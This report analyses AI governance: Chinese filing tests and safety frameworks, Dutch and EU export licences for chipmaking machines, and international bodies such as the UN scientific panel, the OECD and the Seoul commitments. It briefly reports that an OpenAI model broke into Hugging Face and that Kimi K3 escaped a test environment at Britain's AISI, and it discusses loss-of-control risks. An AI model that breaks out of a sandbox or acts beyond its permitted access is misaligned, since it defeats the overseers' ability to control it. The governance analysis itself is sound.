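Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can offer the service to the public in China, but it must do its own reassessment of the model after important updates. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it has force because it is used in filing. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

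The published standard lists the individuals and 41 organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the police ministry. Europe's JTC 21 discloses less about its experts. One of the listed drafters of the tests is Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan had named as prominent in the public debate.

### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, includes an article on AI that commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring. The article gives regulators a legal basis for further rules but does not set a test that developers must pass.

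The new duties for companion chatbots are much more specific. The Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It must also respond when users are in danger and make it easy for them to leave a conversation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, writes that some companies removed their AI agents from app stores because they worried about compliance.

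TC260 addresses more extreme risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. The first version said nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 3.0 focuses on AI agents and robots. It is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, a Chinese law professor says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

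In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. These tell developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

The commerce ministry's October proposal has the clearest thresholds for frontier models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the global top 10 on any of several measures. While the ministry considers the draft, companies must register such exports in advance.

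No released Chinese model is known to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but four have at least 2 trillion parameters. One of them, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion in total but, as its name indicates, uses only 95 billion for each token. By the simple formula for training compute, it would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the computing threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴

The parameter threshold therefore covers large Chinese models that the computing threshold would miss. But a developer could avoid it by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

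### Catastrophic risk or social stability

Many Western commentators think that Chinese AI safety policy mostly protects the Communist Party. The filing tests support this view, since the 31 risks they cover do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, although a question about making a bomb might come under terrorism. A state-led benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and invented facts (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" that threatened China's political system.

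Sacks accepts that party control is central, but argues that Chinese policy also has other aims. She points to a CAC-linked report on frontier risks from September 2026. It covers attacks on power and transport systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and calls for evaluations before deployment. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second TC260 framework, alongside the party's usual focus on content. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

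Both readings fit the evidence because each is based on different documents. The binding rules mostly concern content, personal data and vulnerable users, while the warnings about catastrophe are mostly in frameworks and speeches. The proposed export controls would be binding, and the commerce ministry says they are meant to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But an export licence controls who receives a model and does not require the developer to make it safer. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property.

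The 2023 measures also exclude research and development, so they would not have covered an internal model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The planning agency's proposed life-cycle rules could fill this gap. The agency's official said developers should disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities, but no draft yet specifies when or to whom.

China could redirect its filing system towards dangerous capabilities fairly quickly, because companies are already used to testing before launch. The system would need a separate pass mark for each severe risk, and tests that give the model tools and time to work instead of single questions. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AISI, an ability that a question-and-answer test would not have revealed.

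Chinese developers publish some of their own safety results. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. R1 did better with an external filter, but people who download the parameters can run the model without it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, went further in July 2025 with a framework that sets "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework is voluntary, and it doesn't show what other developers do before releasing a model.

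The government still wants open models. The planning agency said it would encourage them until at least 2030, and the export proposal would exempt technology that is already public and make licensing easier for open-source releases. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in because more restricted American models were less useful. But if the commerce ministry approves open releases automatically, licensing will do little to stop a dangerous model from being released.

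### How outsiders can take part

The simplest way to influence the rules is to comment on a draft. The CAC accepted comments on the companion rules by email or post until 25 January 2026, according to AI Spectrum India. On 2 December the industry ministry said it would seek comments at an unusually early stage, on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots (Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026)). A short comment in Chinese on a specific technical flaw, such as the averaged pass marks in the filing tests, has the best chance of success. An objection to political censorship would almost certainly achieve nothing.

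Foreign companies usually comment through bodies such as the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which know the officials and can raise a complaint without identifying the member behind it. These bodies' priority is market access, so they may be of limited help to a researcher worried about loss of control of AI. Some foreign companies have been able to join TC260's working groups since 2016, but none is among the 41 organisations that drafted the generative AI standard. Europe's standards bodies keep a liaison expert in China, whose office, SESEC, publishes English accounts of TC260's work. International committees such as SC 42 are more open, because foreign experts can work with Chinese colleagues on equal terms. China leads the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

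Scientists can also influence policy through *Track 2* talks, unofficial dialogues in which experts don't represent their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI should copy itself or seek power without human approval. Six months later, the first TC260 framework warned of both dangers. The talks may have influenced the framework, but Chinese researchers could also have taken these ideas from published papers.

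Such talks are useful for testing proposals that officials are not ready to raise in the government channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Participants are usually invited, and joint research is a good way to get to know the people who invite them. Methods for detecting deception or isolating a test environment are fairly safe topics, but results that show how to make a model better at hacking are risky to share because either side could use them.

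### Legal and personal risks

Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign charity that wants to work in China must register an office with the police or file each temporary activity, such as a workshop, through a Chinese partner. The counter-espionage law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" without clearly defining them. Someone who collects unpublished information about a laboratory's models could break this law by accident, and the authorities can stop a foreigner from leaving the country during an investigation.

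Joint research may also count as an export. Under the commerce ministry's interim system, a Chinese laboratory may have to register before it shares a covered model's unpublished source code or parameters with a foreign partner. American researchers face US export controls, which can apply even to a conversation with a foreign colleague. Both sides should get legal advice before they exchange anything that is not already public.

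Chinese participants in talks with foreign colleagues usually risk more, because their careers may depend on officials who dislike what a foreign colleague says or publishes. They should be able to decide which subjects to avoid and whether a joint statement carries their names. Giving them these choices makes the public statements more cautious than the discussions, so people who read only the statements will probably underestimate how much the participants agreed and how much they disagreed.

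## Export licences for chipmaking equipment outside the United States

Chinese developers need advanced chips to train frontier models, and China's chipmakers still need foreign machines to make them. The United States restricted sales by its own toolmakers in October 2022, but it cannot cut off the supply alone because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea control essential parts of it. Those four governments can therefore influence how much computing power Chinese developers have.

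### Where the supply chain narrows

To make a chip, a factory (*fab*) coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material and projects a pattern onto it with a *lithography* machine. Other machines etch material away or deposit new layers, and the fab repeats the cycle dozens of times. An AI chip also needs very fast memory next to the processor.

| Where | What its companies supply | Position in the market | Main control |
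|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines (ASML) | The only commercial maker of the most advanced type | Export licences, since September 2023 for the second most advanced type |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools (Tokyo Electron, Nikon) and light-sensitive materials | One of the three leading toolmaking countries, with the US and the Netherlands | Export restrictions on 23 types of equipment, since July 2023 |
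| Taiwan | Finished chips (TSMC) | Almost every leading AI chip | Permits for sales to listed companies, including Huawei since June 2025 |
| South Korea | Fast memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Most of the world's supply, with the American company Micron third | Government review of exports of designated memory technology |

Lithography machines are the easiest of these products to control. ASML sells a limited number of them, each needs regular maintenance, and they are very large, which makes them much harder to smuggle than chips.

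ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China has never legally received one. ASML had been waiting since the summer of 2019 for a licence to ship one there, but the Dutch government was withholding it under pressure from President Trump, according to EFE's *El tira y afloja entre China y Trump arrastra a ASML* (January 2020). In June 2026 American officials worried that a machine might have reached China anyway, but ASML denied shipping one, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. The current dispute is mostly about the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

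### How the Netherlands introduced its licences

The Dutch government needed less than six months in 2023 to go from announcing the DUV controls to applying them.

1. EU law supplied the power. The EU's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civil and military uses, and its Annex I lists those that need a licence to leave the EU. A member state can add other goods for reasons of public security or human rights, as EUR-Lex explains in *Dual-use export controls*.
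2. The trade ministry assessed the risk. The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave three goals in a letter to parliament of 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023): to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.
3. The government consulted its allies. The Netherlands and Japan had agreed in principle in late 2022 to join the American effort, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*. Dutch officials also sought support from the European Commission and other member states, and worked with the companies affected.
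4. The ministry published the order in the government gazette on 30 June (Staatscourant, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). Parliament did not have to vote, because existing law let the minister set the list.
5. Since 1 September 2023, exporters have had to apply to Dutch customs for a licence, naming the buyer, the final destination and the end user. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine.

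The ministry decides on licences case by case and can attach conditions. Officials also consider whether a buyer might pass the machine on, and can refuse a licence if they have reasonable doubts, according to the minister's 2023 answers to the Dutch House of Representatives. The ministry can revoke a licence if foreign or security policy requires it. In January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for machines going to Chinese customers.

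The order defines a controlled DUV machine by two measurements. One is the smallest feature it can print:

MRF = K × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the lens can gather), and the order sets K at 0.25. A machine meets this part of the definition if the result is 45 nanometres or less. *Immersion* machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35:

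0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

A comparable machine without water has an aperture of at most about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so its maker needs no licence under this rule. The second measurement, *overlay*, is the machine's error in aligning a new pattern with the one below it. The 2023 order covered machines with errors of up to 1.50 nm. In September 2024 the ministry raised the limit to 2.40 nm, because slightly less precise machines could also help to make chips for advanced military uses (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). Controls on certain measuring and inspection equipment followed in April 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025).

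Changing one of these numbers can decide whether a Chinese fab gets a machine, but outsiders have few opportunities to comment. In 2024 the ministry involved the industry before publishing the new rule, which took effect the next day. An independent chip engineer would therefore have to reach the ministry's technical staff early, or give a member of parliament a precise question for the minister. The ministry does have few enough applications to consider them carefully. It expected 24 at first under the 2023 order and then 20 a year.

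### One veto at Wassenaar, and a way around it

The Dutch government would have preferred an international listing, since a buyer can avoid one country's controls by ordering from another. The usual venue is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. The lists are not legally binding, but the EU automatically copies agreed additions into Annex I of its dual-use regulation.

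Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. Schreinemacher told parliament the Netherlands would submit its proposals anyway, but that Russia could block them and agreement was unlikely. Russia has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The proposals and discussions are confidential, so an outsider may not learn which state objected.

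The EU has two ways to control exports of an item when a country vetoes multilateral controls on it. Article 10 of the dual-use regulation lets a member state's authorities require a licence for an item on another member state's national list if they tell the exporter that it may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights, as Steptoe explains in *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to enter into force*. The Commission can also add items to Annex I by delegated act. It did so in September 2025 for items that Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

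The change took effect on 15 November 2025, 32 months after Schreinemacher's letter, and moved the most precise DUV machines from the Dutch list to the EU's. The less precise machines added in 2024 stayed on the Dutch list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). A government that wants to control a new technology should, in practice, start with a national list and then persuade the EU to adopt it, without relying on agreement at Wassenaar.

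### What the controls have done to sales and production

ASML sold much more to China after the DUV controls began than before.

| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |

Chinese companies had a reason to buy before the rules tightened again, and they could still buy less advanced machines without a licence. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Announcing controls long before they apply, or extending them in small steps, gives buyers time to defeat them by stockpiling.

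The recent fall in China's share is also less impressive than it looks. Zhang, in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), puts China at 29.1% of ASML's total sales in 2025, including servicing, and about 20% of the total expected in 2026. ASML's total sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, and it expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. In euros, that gives

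2025: 29.1% × 32.7 ≈ €9.5 billion

2026: 20% × 44.5 ≈ €8.9 billion

ASML's sales to China would fall by only about 6%. Even if they stayed flat, China's share of its total sales would drop to about 21%, because ASML is selling so much more elsewhere.

The machines already in China also need spare parts, software updates and engineers. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies may, even where they could no longer sell the same machine. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that without maintenance the fabs would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. So a servicing ban would affect machines that Chinese companies have already stockpiled. ASML estimates that a ban would also cost it 14% to 15% of its revenue.

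The controls have had more effect on Chinese toolmaking than on Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre-class chips with ASML and Nikon machines. But in April 2026 China still had no domestic equivalent of those machines for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. China's SMEE has a DUV machine, but nobody has confirmed that a fab uses it in production.

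These figures cannot show how many more chips China would have made without the controls. Smuggling and computing power rented abroad make the controls' effect on AI developers even harder to estimate. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that US senators were still questioning Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about chips diverted to China.

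### How independent these governments are

The Dutch and Japanese controls followed an agreement with the United States, so they are weak evidence that either government would restrict exports on its own initiative. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also depend on American parts, which lets the United States claim jurisdiction over their machines through its Foreign Direct Product Rule.

But the Dutch government has not done everything Washington wanted. It still allows servicing, and for much of 2026 it has opposed the MATCH Act, a US bill that would give allies 150 days to match American controls before the US imposed its own on their companies. Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* quotes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warning in June against "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group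 on AI supply chains that also includes Japan and South Korea. In November he told parliament that if the act passed, the Netherlands would ask the US not to enforce it.

By early December the leaders of both houses of Congress had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Eastland, they softened the servicing provisions from a ban on ASML to a requirement for American permission. If the bill becomes law in this form, the Dutch ministry will still issue licences, but the US government will have a veto for many Chinese customers.

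### Could the lever serve safety?

None of the three Dutch licensing goals concerns the safety of AI models. Slowing Chinese chip production may reduce the number of companies that can train a frontier model, but it does not make those companies test their models more carefully. It may also lengthen American developers' lead, which they could use to do safety work or to release models faster.

In theory, the legal power could support a safety condition. The Netherlands requires a licence for every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan. A Dutch minister could therefore license a machine for TSMC on condition that the company report unusually large orders for AI chips, and argue that this protects public security. This would go well beyond the current purpose of licence conditions, which is mainly to ensure that machines reach the stated user. Taiwan and the United States would probably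 object.

Requiring companies to report large computing clusters would be more direct. In 2023, President Biden ordered US companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster has ten times the capacity of the one in the earlier hardware-based estimate of training compute, and could reach the Korean and Californian thresholds in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

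A reporting rule for large computing clusters would have to come from the governments of countries with data centres, whether or not those countries make chips. Operators could report each cluster's size and largest customers, which would help a regulator notice a training run before the model exists. A developer could avoid a size threshold by spreading the work over several smaller clusters, so the rule would also have to count linked sites together.

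Chips that reveal their location could help to check such reports. In one method, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A slow response proves little, since a busy network can also cause a delay. The method can confirm that a chip is in Singapore, for example, but it cannot locate a chip that has stopped responding.

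Congress has included the Chip Security Act in the same defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of the December hearing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits.

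Because Nvidia is American, the US can impose tracking on most leading AI chips without help from Taiwan or the Netherlands. Those governments would have a larger role if they wanted audits that the US did not control, or wanted the rule to cover chips that TSMC makes for companies outside the US. Chips made in China would remain outside the system unless China joined, for example through a treaty that used chip-based checks. Location tracking also can't show what a chip is computing, so it can support a safety rule but not replace one.

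### Separate supply chains

ASML's managers argue that further restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. If China succeeded, the Dutch and Japanese governments would lose their leverage, and foreign inspectors would know less about Chinese computing power. China could also retaliate. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, CSIS points to China's export restrictions on critical minerals and warns that disrupting the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC would raise memory prices worldwide. A government that feels under economic attack is also less likely to agree to inspections of its data centres.

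Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that gaps in the current controls help China advance. Chinese companies can buy equipment for an older fab and later move it to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). China was also trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, so selling it more machines would not necessarily make it stop. ASML has an interest in the opposite conclusion, but its warning may still be right.

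Whether controls should be written into law or left to the executive depends partly on whether anyone intends to trade them for something. The Netherlands can add or remove a machine by ministerial order, so it could offer to relax a restriction if China accepted a safety measure in return. The MATCH Act would write the main American controls into law, so no president could lift them without Congress. This would make the controls more dependable but much harder to use in a negotiation.

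## How international bodies produce shared evidence and voluntary commitments

The United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits produce scientific assessments, principles, company pledges and joint tests. A developer can ignore all of these without breaking a law, and no international body can fine a developer or refuse an export licence. This work gains force when someone with legal power uses it.

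### Two scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and its risks. It began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, when the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. Participating governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to change. The report depends heavily on one government because Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. The United States declined to back the second edition.

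The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit and a more formal basis. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At most two members can share a nationality or an employer, and the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese members. According to the Inquirer, the United States objected that authoritarian regimes might influence such a body and that the selection had not been transparent.

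The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must publish one report a year, can add shorter briefs, and may not prescribe policy. It wrote its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 in about six weeks. In it, the panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, most of them run by companies, and found that these instruments rarely measure their own effects. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, called the findings "the minimum we all agree on" at a United Nations briefing.

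The first brief came out on 21 September, two months after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. The brief concluded that stopping the Hugging Face incident did not guarantee that people can keep more capable agents under control, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

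| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Who chooses the writers | The chair and his team | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | A bureau of scientists, mostly from government nominations |
| What governments can do to the text | Comment through advisers | Nothing formal | Approve the summary line by line |
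| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the UN panel. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested an advisory council to review the annual report as a compromise, but the resolution doesn't include one.

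As a result, governments cannot weaken the UN panel's wording, but they have not approved it either, so a minister can dismiss the report as the opinion of 40 individuals. The same minister would find it awkward to dispute an IPCC summary that their own officials had accepted line by line.

Companies and donors could also put pressure on the panel. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They say these omissions are not evidence of capture. They also object that the report plays down disagreements, although recording them is part of the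 panel's job. This seems the more serious problem, because a government choosing between two policies needs to know where the experts differ.

Although the report is barred from prescribing policy, it comes close to doing so when it calls regular talks between developers, states and scientists "critical" and describes a UN platform for them as a promising option.

The two assessments are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report for its central point, the evidence dilemma. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two separate teams.

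Both bodies summarise existing research, so a researcher can influence them by publishing a clear result before drafting starts and sending it to the member who covers the subject. The July report included evidence only up to May.

### Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

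The meeting produced a summary that its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote under their own authority. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills needs sustained investment.
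- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Governments would be unlikely to object to any of these four areas. None includes a *red line*, such as a ban on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. Civil society groups had asked for red lines, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, and Secretary-General António Guterres had named them as a priority.

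The New York meeting on 3 and 4 May 2027 has the harder task of producing a negotiated text. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Because governments will negotiate the text themselves, they will have more reason to stand by it but also more opportunity to weaken it. The text will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. That review can also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue, so governments can let the panel's mandate lapse even though they cannot edit its findings.

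Someone who wants a particular phrase in the common understandings should propose it to a foreign ministry well before May, because by then the co-chairs will probably have a draft.

Interest in safety has grown since Geneva. According to the UN's technology envoy, cited in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The UN and Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers did not plan to negotiate rules. Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

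### The OECD's definition and the G7's questionnaire

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society did the preparatory work, and member governments agreed the final text by consensus. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, AI should be fair, transparent, robust and accountable. The definition of an AI system has been their most influential part.

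The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including statistical methods. Such a list could cover ordinary data analysis and might miss techniques developed later. In November 2023 the OECD updated its own definition to describe an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on a month later, uses almost the same words. California's SB 53 also borrows the central phrase, and the UN panel explains AI in very similar terms.

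The word "infers" largely determines which systems the definition covers. It excludes a tax calculator that only applies rules its programmers wrote, but includes hiring software that has learned from past decisions. The definition determines only who is covered, so each legislature still had to write the duties, which vary widely.

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct through their Hiroshima process. It lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code.

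Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several Japanese companies and a private school in South Korea. Meta and xAI did not answer. The answers put some practices on record in one place and let the OECD see, for example, that tools for marking AI-generated content were rare outside some large companies.

The reports are weak evidence of safety because companies answer open questions in their own words and nobody audits the answers. Two companies might both report that outsiders test their models, when one gave a team full access for two months and the other gave a contractor a week with the public version. The organisers updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the G7 leaders' texts from their June summit did not mention the process. Companies have little to gain from giving detailed answers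 if the governments that asked for them lose interest.

### From the Seoul pledge to company practice

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each also promised to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

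OpenAI and Anthropic already had such frameworks, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so their frameworks are weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others provide better evidence, because they published theirs in the last weeks before the deadline, with no other obvious reason to do so then.

Others were late. xAI released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Mistral was among the signatories that had published nothing. It later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

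In 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or say which capabilities would make them pause development. These were the most common gaps, and they mattered most to the Seoul text because a pledge to stop at a threshold has little content if the company never specifies the threshold.

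The commitments also lack an official body to settle disputes over whether companies have kept them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the main safety information only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

### What Paris and New Delhi did to the agenda

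The summit series began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit. Paris then hosted the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Paris organisers focused mostly on investment, jobs and public-interest AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government, which had started the series, refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because the text had too little on national security.

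The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration after not signing the previous summit's. More than 80 countries, including China, also endorsed the declaration, which concentrated on access, skills and economic development. Companies at the summit made new voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they do not require companies to stop any of their activities.

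Neither summit produced an official account of who had kept the Seoul commitments, although Paris was the deadline, which left charities and researchers to work it out. Broader agendas brought in countries that had seen frontier safety as a concern of rich countries, and some of them now want to discuss it at the UN. But the broader agendas also meant that for about two years no summit asked developers for anything as specific as the Seoul text.

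### Joint tests by government institutes

Ten governments and the European Commission agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suited American politics better and is also a fair description of the members' joint work, since they compare testing methods and do not set rules.

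Singapore led an exercise in which testers from eight countries and the EU checked whether language models' safeguards work outside English. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both a language model and people who knew the language graded the answers.

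The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the automatic grader, which sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A company that tests in English and uses another model to grade the results could therefore miss failures in other languages. Literal translation also caused problems, because a prompt about a local crime or custom may make no sense in another country. The UN panel cites a more serious error from Tigrinya, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

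No single institute could easily have run this exercise, because few have staff who can judge answers in ten languages. But the exercise did not settle the question of access to the strongest closed models, because the testers used open-weight ones. Membership of the network does not give an institute a right to such access, as AISI found in September 2026. Members also don't have to share unpublished results with one another. China, whose developers make many of the leading open-weight models, is not a member.

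### China's alternative

China is setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a partner that helps countries build their own AI industries rather than an exclusive club.

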